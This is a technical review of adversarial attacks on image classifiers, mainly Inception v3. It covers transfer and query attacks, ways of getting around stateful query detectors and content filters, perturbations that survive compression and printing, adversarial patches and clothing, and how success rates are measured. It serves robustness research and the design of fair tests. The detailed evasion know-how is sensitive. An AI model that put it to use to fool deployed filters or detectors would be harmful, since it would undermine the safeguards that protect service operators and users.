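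If the ordinary error rate is 38.4%, 61.6% of the images were labelled correctly before any attack. The last column is an estimate of how many of those were mislabelled after each attack. DRA is a 2022 method that retrains the surrogate before attacking it.

| Attack | Reported success rate | Estimated success on images the model had right |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 39.7% | 2% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 4% |
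| MEF | 47.6% | 15% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 37% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 53% |

So the model would probably make nearly all of the 40% of errors under weak attacks on unaltered images too, while OPS and DRA cause substantial additional errors. Randomised smoothing, another defence, shows the same pattern, with weak attacks scoring about 26% to 28%. Running the unaltered images through each model would show how many errors the attacks cause. The problem should be much smaller for Inception v3, which classifies most such images correctly.

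### Aiming at a particular label

Targeted attacks transfer much less easily, because the target model has to make one specific mistake out of 999. Dong and colleagues used six surrogates and a budget of 48/255, three times the usual limit, but Inception v3 gave the chosen label only 17.6% of the time. In their competition work, they saw no transfer of targeted attacks, so they attacked several widely used public models instead and won with an average success rate of 40%. Many defences may have been built on those same models, so this result is weak evidence that targeted attacks transfer.

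Extra steps, which hurt the untargeted iterative method, can help here. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 with different numbers of steps:

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Input diversity | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
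| Admix, which mixes in parts of other images | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Admix with reverse perturbation | 0.6% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Before computing each gradient, reverse perturbation adds a small change to the image that weakens the attack as much as possible. This steers the attack towards images that still fool the model after small changes. Running more steps did not improve attacks that used momentum alone, so a long run is only useful if the attack also has a way to limit overfitting.

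Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for their targeted tests. Two ensemble attacks scored almost 99% on Inception v3, probably because that model was one of their surrogates. The best transfer result was 79.4%, from L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step. L2T wasn't designed specifically for targeted attacks, but it beat Everywhere, a purpose-built attack that scored 44.5%. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the state of the art in this group, but their table contradicts this.

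The success rate of OPS on Inception v3 drops from 98.7% to 27.3% when the attack has to produce a particular label. Its targeted success rate is higher, at 45.2%, on the adversarially trained model, where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3%. OPS may create features of the target class that robust models recognise. But it is unusual for a defended model to be easier to steer than an undefended one, so someone should repeat the test before relying on the result.

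### From convolutional networks to transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them using a mechanism called attention. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image, so a perturbation that exploits those filters may have little effect on a transformer. In the benchmark, the momentum attack succeeds on 57.9% of images against VGG-16, another convolutional network, but on 14.5% against ViT. Its success rate against the other three transformers is between 22% and 29%.

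Simple averaging over four convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3) raises the success rate on ViT to 32.2%. OPS, a better method, reaches 90.6% with ResNet-50 alone. The difference in architecture therefore makes transfer harder but doesn't prevent it.

Attacks made on vision transformers can also fool convolutional networks. LL2S, an attack that uses ViT as its surrogate, fools Inception v3 on 79.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 76.8%. It randomly varies parts of the transformer, including its attention, to make the surrogate less predictable.

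Researchers have extended transfer attacks to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. Many of these models learn to represent a picture and its description as nearby points in a shared numerical space, and an attack can move those points apart. Wang and colleagues review one such attack, VLATTACK, which alters both the picture and the text and transfers to models it wasn't built on. Their benchmark doesn't include attacks on vision-language models, so its success rates can't be applied to those models.

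### Choices that change the result

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack. Here are four results for the momentum method against Inception v3, all with ten steps and a budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate | Success on Inception v3 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6% | Dong and colleagues |
| Inception v4 | 65.6% | Dong and colleagues |
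| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.8% | Dong and colleagues |

The first figure comes from different images and software, but the other three are directly comparable. Networks related to Inception v3 make the best surrogates for attacking it. Attacks made on Inception v3 transfer less well to those two networks, fooling them less than half the time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found a similar imbalance, with adversarial examples transferring well from VGG-16 to Inception v2 but not the other way round.

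How well an attack transfers depends on how the models were trained as well as on their architecture. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. Two models called "ResNet-50" can also differ, because torchvision has released newer weights for its ResNet models, which Wang and colleagues describe as more robust. They recommend the newer weights for future tests, so those results may not match older ones.

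*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that resizing an adversarial example to fit a network with a different input size could sharply reduce its success. Its experiments avoided resizing by cropping images that were too large and adding a white border to those that were too small. A tester should therefore report the image size used in the attack (224 by 224 pixels in the 2026 benchmark) and any resizing done before the image reached the target model.

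A larger perturbation budget nearly always helps attacks transfer. When Dong and colleagues varied it from 1/255 to 40/255, transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks on a network's internal features generally need a larger budget than other methods to stay effective, so a ranking of attacks at 16/255 may not hold at 4/255.

Smaller differences in settings can also add up to a gap of 12 points between two papers testing the same attack. For momentum attacks made on Inception v3 and used on Inception v4, Dong and colleagues report a success rate of 48.8%, while Xie and colleagues report 36.6%. Xie and colleagues used a budget of 15/255 instead of 16/255, which would explain only about three points if success grows linearly with the budget. They also took about 18 steps of 1/255 instead of ten of 1.6/255, and chose different images.

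## Attacks that only query the model

In a query attack, unlike a transfer attack, the attacker sends images to the target model and uses its outputs to improve the next image. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or a surrogate model, but may need many queries. The number depends mainly on whether the model returns scores or only its top label.

### When the model returns scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores can use them to estimate a slope. They query the model twice, once with one value in the image raised by a small amount h and once with that value lowered by h from its original level. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2h, approximates the slope for that value. Inception v3 takes 268,203 values as input, so one full gradient requires 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries, and a ten-step attack requires more than 5 million.

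Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change every value at once instead. Their attack adds a random pattern u to the image and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. If F(x) is the probability that the model gives the target label, n patterns yield this estimate of the gradient:

g ≈ 1/(2σn) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

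Each uᵢ is a list of 268,203 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The attack adds a pattern to its gradient estimate if the pattern raises the target's probability, and subtracts it if the pattern lowers that probability. The attack then takes a PGD step along the sign of the estimate. This way of estimating a gradient is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES).

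Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy images for each estimate, less than a ten-thousandth of the number of queries the naive method needs. Each estimate is very poor. With 25 pairs of images, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25 / 268,203), or 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 a right angle. But as long as the model is roughly linear over such short distances, the estimate always points at least slightly uphill. Its errors also differ from one step to the next, so they partly cancel while the small correct part accumulates. The paper cites a theorem that the number of noise patterns needed to estimate the gradient's length doesn't grow with the size of the image, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate direction.

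The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. At each step, it picks a square at a random place in the image, moves the colours inside it to the edge of the perturbation budget, and queries the model once. It keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on. In its developers' tests on three ImageNet models, successful attacks needed far fewer queries on average than those of the rival score-based methods.

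### When the model returns only a label

Most small changes to a photograph leave its label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels can't measure a gradient directly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting from an image whose label would be wrong for the original photograph. For a targeted attack, that image can be a real photograph of the target class. The attack alternates between random steps along the decision boundary and small steps towards the original, and keeps only the steps that preserve the wrong label. For example, a picture of a dog might gradually turn into a picture of skiers while the model still labels it "dog".

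An attack like this has a wrong label from the beginning, so the measure of progress is how close it gets to the original within a given number of queries. HopSkipJump, a later method, gets closer by using the labels to estimate a direction:

1. On the straight line between the misclassified image and the original, find the point where the label changes. Repeated halving locates it to within a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries.
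2. Add many small random patterns to the image at that point, one at a time, and record the label for each.
3. Average the patterns, counting a pattern as positive if the label is still wrong and as negative if the correct label returns.
4. Move the image in the resulting direction, further into the misclassified region, and go back to the first step.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write the third step as

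direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + αu_b) · u_b

where B is the number of patterns, α is their strength, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. It resembles the NES formula, with a yes-or-no answer in place of the difference in scores. It works only near the boundary, because anywhere else the answers are all the same and the average is just noise.

Against an undefended ResNet-18, Sitawarin and colleagues measured an average L2 perturbation of 3.6 for HopSkipJump and 4.6 for the Boundary Attack when any wrong label counted as a success. When the attack had to produce a specific label, the averages were 32.2 and 36.7. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on Inception v3 needed 0.32 for any wrong label and 0.96 for an average target. The models and image sizes differ, but the perturbations from the label-only attacks were at least ten times larger, which suggests that an attacker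 who sees only labels has to change the image much more.

Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score. Their label-only attack queries 50 copies of the image, each with slight random noise, and uses the share that receive the target label as the score. It then uses NES to estimate the gradient from this score at 50 points, so each estimate takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries.

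### Results on Inception v3

The model attacked in those experiments was a pretrained Inception v3 with 78% top-1 accuracy. The L-infinity budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, and each image had a randomly chosen target label. The last column adds the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for a commercial image filter, without counting the filter's free allowance.

| What the model returns | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
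|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

In the middle row, the attack starts with a photograph of the target class and moves it towards the original in stages, keeping the target label ranked first. The attack needs more than 200 times as many queries when the model returns no scores as when it returns all of them. The 90% success rate in the last row is less certain than the others because it comes from 100 images, so chance alone could move it by about six points.

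The same team made Google's commercial image-labelling service label a picture of skiers as "dog", using a larger perturbation budget of 0.1. This was the first targeted attack on the service, but the paper shows only one picture, and a result from 2018 is weak evidence of how the service would behave now.

Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query attacks on one image from each of the 1,000 classes, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. They stopped untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries and targeted ones after 100,000, which were much stricter limits than the million queries Ilyas and colleagues had allowed their score-based attack. That attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, so it would have failed on more than half of its images with a limit of 10,000.

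NES also looks weak next to newer methods. When Zheng and colleagues varied the maximum perturbation for score-based attacks, NES succeeded on only 79% of images at 32/255, while every other method reached 100%. At 1/255, no method exceeded 31%. Among methods that rely on random search, the Square Attack performed best using scores and RayS performed best using labels. The best methods overall, MCG for scores and CISA for labels, also use a surrogate model to reduce the number of queries, but *TransferBench* (2025) found that refining surrogate-based attacks with queries brought little or no benefit in harder settings.

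Inception v3 was one of five undefended ImageNet models that Zheng and colleagues compared. They measured how hard each model was to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. Two newer networks, ConvNeXt and ViT, were usually the hardest, and ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier. For some attacks, including Sign-OPT and Bandits, Inception v3 was about as hard as the two newer networks, or harder. Zheng and colleagues attribute the harder models' resistance to smoother decision boundaries, but the evidence is thin because their plots show a single slice through three randomly chosen images.

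### What a query costs

An average query count can be misleadingly low for an attack that often fails, if the average covers only successful attempts. Zheng and colleagues average over successful attacks only, and the Square Attack figures above are also averages of this kind. Some images resisted every method or took a very large number of queries, and an attack that fails on all of those can have a lower average than one that eventually succeeds on some of them. A tester can avoid this by reporting the success rate at several fixed limits, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, with every attacked image in the denominator.

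Few of these tests limit how fast the attacker can query the model. At one query per second, the median score-based attack on Inception v3 would take a little over three hours, while the median label-only attack would take 31 days.

Some queries are also riskier than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) points out that most security systems exist to catch bad content, and that each query they catch can lead to throttling or a suspended account. If someone used HopSkipJump to get a banned picture past a filter, the filter would probably recognise the picture in about half of the random probes, because the attack stays close to the decision boundary. Over 10,000 queries, the filter would flag the same user thousands of times. The paper concludes that existing label-only attacks are probably ineffective against such systems, even if they use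 few queries in total.

### When the service alters the picture first

Most published tests send the altered image straight to the network. A real service usually resizes, crops or compresses an upload first, and the attacker may not know how. If two queries differ only in details that this processing removes, the model receives the same input twice and the attacker learns nothing from the second query.

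Sitawarin and colleagues placed several such steps in front of their ResNet-18. The table shows the average L2 perturbations for untargeted HopSkipJump, measured on the image the attacker submits. In the last column, the attacker knows the step and adapts to it.

| What happens to the picture first | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
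| Shrinking from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| The same, with bilinear interpolation | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The paper describes existing attacks as up to seven times less effective, the figure in the bilinear row. Much of the increase in L2 length comes from the larger image. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has about 21 times as many values as a 224 × 224 one, so the same average change per value gives an L2 length about 4.6 times as large. This accounts for the full rise from 3.6 to 16.5, and the altered image would look no worse than before. With bilinear interpolation, the average change per value is about 1.5 times as large. Rounding and compression don't enlarge the image, so the last two rows show a real loss of effectiveness.

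The adapted attack does much better in every row. Sitawarin and colleagues also state that even the least efficient adapted attack beats all the ordinary ones. Their results support this for shrinking but not for cropping, where adapted Sign-OPT, a weak attack, averages 5.8 against 4.2 for ordinary HopSkipJump.

Keeping the preprocessing secret gives little protection, because an attacker can work it out by testing guesses. On models hosted by Hugging Face, it took an average of 49 queries to identify the resizing setting when it was a common one, such as Inception v3's 299 pixels, and 70 to identify the JPEG quality. When the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, identifying it took an average of 632 queries. An attacker only has to do this once per service and can then use the answer for every image.

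The Inception v3 results also don't account for the rounding that occurs when images are saved as ordinary 8-bit files. The score-based attack in the earlier table used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step such a file can record. If the attacker started from an ordinary photograph and saved the first noisy copies in this format, about 95% of the values would round back to their originals. The label-only attack builds its score from 50 noisy copies, with noise that never exceeds 0.001, so copies of an ordinary photograph would all be identical once saved. Against a service that accepts only these files, an attacker would need stronger noise, and the query counts could be quite different.

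### Detecting an attack from its queries

A query attack sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary users do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a service keep a history of queries and look for such sequences. They also designed the first countermeasure, query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each picture so that the queries look less alike, but their detector withstood it.

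Later detectors improved on this one, but in 2023 an attack called OARS, which adapts its queries to avoid detection, defeated several of them. OARS never succeeded against three newer detectors, according to the papers that introduced them. GWAD looks for patterns in the differences between successive queries, QPA links similar queries in a graph, and AdvQDet compares each picture with earlier ones using a neural network trained to recognise altered copies.

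Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested all three again. They used the ordinary Square Attack and a new attack designed to make successive queries look different. These are the success rates at an L-infinity budget of 0.05:

| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | New attack, one run | New attack, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
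| GWAD (CIFAR-10) | 99.8% | – | – |
| QPA (ImageNet) | 32.5% | 34.5% | 54.5% after 4 restarts |
| AdvQDet (ImageNet) | 4.5% | 21.0% | 39.0% after 9 restarts |
| AdvQDet with random cropping (ImageNet) | – | 11.0% | 21.5% after 9 restarts |

So the claims of complete protection were wrong, but some detectors held up much better than others. The 4.5% success rate against AdvQDet consists entirely of images that the model got wrong on the first query, when there was no sequence to detect. GWAD did better under the L2 limit that its developers had set, where the most successful attack worked 63.7% of the time. QPA's developers had also tested mostly L2 attacks, and it still did well against those, with the Square Attack succeeding only 1% of the time.

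The restarts assume that the detector's history is emptied between runs. QPA's developers suggest emptying it every 24 hours, so an attacker who waited for each reset would need about four days to reach 54.5%. AdvQDet also flagged about 41% of the new attack's queries in the first run, or more than 280 of the 700 allowed for each image. Flags didn't stop the attack in the test, but a service that suspended accounts after a few flags would force the attacker to keep opening new ones.

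Strict rules of that kind would also flag innocent users. Ali and colleagues ran AdvQDet on photographs of German traffic signs to see how often a picture of one sign triggered an alarm because it resembled a picture of another. At the looser of two similarity thresholds, all 60 pictures of a 20 km/h speed limit triggered an alarm. At the stricter threshold, only a third of them did, but 73% of the pictures of an 80 km/h limit still did. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the label it gave to the most similar earlier picture, so a false alarm can also produce a wrong label. Speed-limit signs are unusually hard to tell apart because they differ only in their numbers, so the false-alarm rate should be lower for more varied photographs.

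Random cropping, in the last row of the table, roughly halved the new attack's success rate by removing part of the border, which the attack used to disguise its queries. More queries and other changes brought the rate back up from 11% to 17% in a single run. None of these detectors was designed to stop a transfer attack, which can succeed on its first query.

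## Perturbations that survive saving, resizing and photographing

An attacker has to save a picture as a file to upload it and usually has to print it to show it to a camera, and either step can undo the attack.

### Rounding to whole numbers

Part of a perturbation is most often lost when the image is saved, because attack software computes decimal values, but JPEG, BMP and most PNG files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*DMS*, 2024) note that formats such as TIFF and OpenEXR can store decimals, but AI researchers rarely use them.

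Suppose three pixel values start at 100, and an attack changes them to 100.4, 99.7 and 101.2. Saving the file rounds them to 100, 100 and 101. The first two changes are lost because they are smaller than 0.5, and the third shrinks from 1.2 to 1. If every change in the picture is smaller than 0.5, the saved file is identical to the original photograph.

Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation survive worst, partly because their changes are small. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.32 to get any wrong label from Inception v3. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.16 of a step per value, which rounding would erase. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, calculate that a random perturbation with an L2 length below 0.1 almost always disappears at 299 × 299. They also point out that these attacks stop just past the decision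 boundary, where a slight disturbance can restore the correct label.

Rounding is much less likely to erase larger perturbations. In a 299×299 RGB image, the rounding errors have a combined L2 length of about 0.59, compared with 16.2 for a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran public attack code with its default settings and checked the success rate before and after rounding. These are some of their results for Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet photographs:

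| Attack | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| Momentum | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS, an early smallest-perturbation attack | 100% | 77% |
| NES | 100% | 53% |
| Bandits, another score-based query attack | 94% | 11% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% |

The basic iterative method loses nothing to rounding because it changes each pixel value by exactly one level at a time. But the attack library Foolbox ran the same method and then searched for the decision boundary between the original and the altered image, and rounding then undid 90% of the successful attacks.

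The 10% figure for Carlini and Wagner's attack applies to the public code, which lacked the search that repairs rounded images. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the image still fools the classifier after rounding. When Bu and colleagues tested a version with that search on handwritten digits, far more of its images survived rounding.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap on Inception v3. After rounding, PGD succeeded 96.07% of the time and Carlini and Wagner's attack 24.59%. The latter still succeeded 82.00% of the time when they cut off the decimals instead of rounding. This is probably because cutting turns a change of −0.1 into a full step down, so it enlarges about half of the tiny changes instead of deleting them. Their method rounds each value in whichever direction raises the loss, which brings the figure to 96.32% but increases the perturbation's L2 norm.

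Another remedy is to round after every step, so that later steps can correct the rounding error. This reduced the average L2 length of the perturbations from Zhang and colleagues' attack on Inception v3 from 1.43 to 0.32, with every image still misclassified. Even then, rounding makes perturbations larger. DDN's averaged 0.43 with rounding and 0.28 without it, so L2 results from two papers are comparable only if both papers treat rounding the same way.

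### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression can easily erase faint, fine-grained perturbations. It divides the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, represents each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an older ImageNet network with 58% accuracy, using the fast gradient sign method. They then compressed the altered images at quality 75:

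| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression undid much of the smallest perturbation but little of the largest. To test whether any noise would do the same, the changes JPEG had made at 1/255 were added back in scrambled positions. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the structure of the JPEG changes matters as well as their size.

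Iterative attacks can be more fragile. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, attacked a ResNet-50 on ten easy ImageNet classes with the basic iterative method at 4/255. Accuracy was 6% without compression and 99% with JPEG at quality 25. Quality 25 is heavy compression, though, and the attack still lowered accuracy at qualities 75 and 95, which are closer to normal use. An attacker can also plan for compression by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of it, which reduced accuracy at quality 25 from 99% to 28%.

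In a similar result on a different task, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly weakened attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, but that the detectors generally still misclassified the altered images.

Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Shrinking an image from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 leaves 44% fewer pixels, and most methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8, an equal average of the two cancels it. Enlarging the image again doesn't restore the lost detail.

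*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels was enough to stop single-step and iterative attacks from transferring. But resizing doesn't always weaken attacks this much. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a test that resized images from 299 pixels to 399, then to 199 and back to 299. Every attack became less successful on Inception v3, its white-box target, but the gradient-based attacks were only slightly less successful on two other networks.

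As with JPEG, the attacker can include the resizing in the gradient calculation, but the attack then has to use the same resizing code as the target. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) found that bilinear resizing in TensorFlow 1.13 and earlier differed from that in PIL, a common Python image library. The mismatch lowered the success rate of attacks that stopped as soon as they had fooled the model.

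### Testing the saved file

If the threat model involves image files, the tester should save each altered image, reload it and run the target's normal preprocessing before checking the label. The tester should also measure the perturbation's size from the saved file. PNG is the safest format because it loses nothing beyond the rounding of pixel values.

torchvision's preprocessing creates a trap here. If the tester saves a 299 × 299 altered image and reloads it in the standard way, the usual resizing and cropping remove about a quarter of the altered picture and stretch the rest. An attacker who has to go through this preprocessing should alter the full-size photograph and compute the gradient through the resizing and cropping. If the service accepts 299 × 299 images without resizing them, the tester can skip that step but should say so.

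It helps to record the success rate before saving, after reloading and after preprocessing. A drop after reloading suggests rounding or compression, and a drop after preprocessing suggests resizing or cropping.

### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether their attacks on Inception v3 still worked after the images were printed and photographed. They printed original and altered images side by side on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a handheld Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor lighting, pointing it roughly straight at the page. QR codes in the corners let software straighten each photograph and crop the pictures to their original size, and Inception v3 then classified them.

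Each combination of attack and budget had 102 images. Among those that Inception v3 labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the team measured the share that it labelled correctly again once they were photographed. The table gives the remaining share, which it still labelled wrongly. The last column includes only images on which the attack had already worked, with a confidence of at least 80% in the wrong label.

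| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, confident errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |

The attack that was most effective on digital files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. With perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel on randomly chosen images, the least-likely-class attack left Inception v3 with 1% accuracy on the digital files but 60% on the photographs. For the single-step method, accuracy was 36% on both.

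Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disrupt. The single-step method's perturbation is cruder, so more of it is likely to remain. The last column supports their explanation, because images on which the iterative attacks had made the model very confident survived less often than random ones. High confidence on the digital file is therefore a poor predictor of whether an image will still fool the model after being photographed.

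Photographing a picture can change its label without any attack, so some of the apparent survivals are ordinary errors. Of the least-likely-class images that the model confidently misclassified at 2/255, 6.9% survived being photographed, but the model also mislabelled 7.8% of the photographs of the unaltered originals. The samples are small, which may be why that attack seems to survive better at 2/255 than at 4/255.

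To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, the team applied simpler changes to 1,000 images by computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the single-step and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

### Averaging over many views

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to prepare their images for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the changes of view part of the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

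E[ J(T(x′), t) + λ · d(T(x′), T(x)) ]

Here T is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale or lighting, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. J is the loss for the target label t. The distance d measures the visible colour difference from the original, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose one altered image has a loss of 0.1 straight on and 8 when rotated, while another has a loss of 1 in both views. An ordinary attack would select the first because it minimises only the straight-on loss. Expectation over transformation minimises the average loss, so it would select the second, which averages 1 rather than 4.05. At each step, it draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the gradients. Input diversity, the transfer method described earlier, is similar but uses one random version per step. Researchers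 also use expectation over transformation against defences that randomise their input.

Athalye and colleagues first tested their attack on 1,000 2D images, which they rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaled by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifted slightly in brightness, and added noise to. Inception v3 gave the randomly chosen target label in 96.4% of the transformed views and the correct label in 0.9%. Without the perturbation, it gave the correct label in 70.0% of views.

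They then made solid objects. For a model turtle, the attack altered the surface colours while simulating views from any angle, with varying distance, lighting, camera noise and printer colour errors. The team 3D-printed the turtle and took 100 photographs while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled it "rifle", the target, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, the model gave the target label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

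This is strong evidence that a change of viewpoint doesn't necessarily stop an attack, but weaker evidence of a practical threat, since the team tested only two printed objects and had Inception v3's weights. Making the attack work across a wider range of views also generally requires a larger perturbation.

### Patches

In a patch attack, the attacker may change pixel values by any amount, but only within a small area such as a sticker. The usual L-infinity budgets therefore don't apply, and the threat model should instead state the patch's area and whether the attacker controls its position.

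*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printed patch that works in many different scenes, so the attacker needn't know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in the picture. The patch was optimised with expectation over transformation. In the paper's demonstration, placing a sticker designed for the label "toaster" on a table made the classifier label the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

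People can see a patch, although they may take it for an ordinary sticker. A careful test of a patch meant to produce the label "toaster" would also try an ordinary picture of a toaster, printed at the same size as the patch, because ImageNet classifiers choose one label for the whole image and "toaster" might be a reasonable choice if the image contains one.

### Recent physical tests

Recent physical tests mostly attack systems other than Inception v3, and their results are mixed. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches around the edges of traffic signs. The patches succeeded less often in print than in digital images, but about equally often from different viewing angles. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the patches would work from a car at normal road distances.

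Some attacks use a projector to shine a pattern onto an object. *CAPAA* (2025) reports that patterns optimised for one classifier often fail on others, and proposes optimising against several classifiers at once.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes printed clothes meant to hide the wearer from software that detects people. In a digital test on an undefended detector, average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false alarms, was 88.52% with a random pattern and 0.03% with the adversarial one. In the physical test, the clothes were worn by two people in their twenties, 178 to 188 cm tall, so the test can't show how well the pattern works on people of other shapes and sizes.

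*AdvScene* (2026) criticises the way researchers usually test patches. One existing collection has more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural scenes, but a tester can't move the camera in a finished photograph. *AdvScene* therefore reconstructs real scenes from photographs so that testers can vary the conditions in a controlled way. Testers without this control should at least report the distances, angles and lighting they used, and the model's error rate on the unaltered object under the same conditions.

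## Measuring the result

Most attack tests report either robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label, or with the target label in a targeted attack. Researchers disagree about which images to include when calculating the success rate, so one test can give two quite different rates.

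### The denominator

Suppose a tester attacks Inception v3 on 1,000 images. The model classifies 780 correctly before the attack and 200 after it, and the attack doesn't correct any of the 220 original mistakes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack, all images | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Success rate among images first classified correctly | 580 / 780 | 74.4% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

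The 80% includes 220 mistakes that the classifier made without any attack, but papers use "attack success rate" for both of the first two figures. *AttackBench* (Cinà and colleagues) divides by all the images, so the success rate and robust accuracy always add up to 100%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the correctly classified images for untargeted attacks and by all the images for targeted ones.

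A success rate that leaves out the model's original mistakes isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make an inaccurate model look robust. On the 1,000 validation images in the 2019 benchmark, Inception v3 classified 78.0% correctly without an attack, and a model trained with the defence ALP classified 49.0% correctly. If an attack left Inception v3 with 200 correct answers and the ALP model with 180, its success rate would be 74.4% against Inception v3 and 63.3% against the ALP model, even though the ALP model got fewer images right. If a tester reports the number of images, the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy, readers can work out the other figures.

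A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this value exactly for a large network. An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so a result of 20% means that the true value is at most 20%. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

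### Which images, and how many

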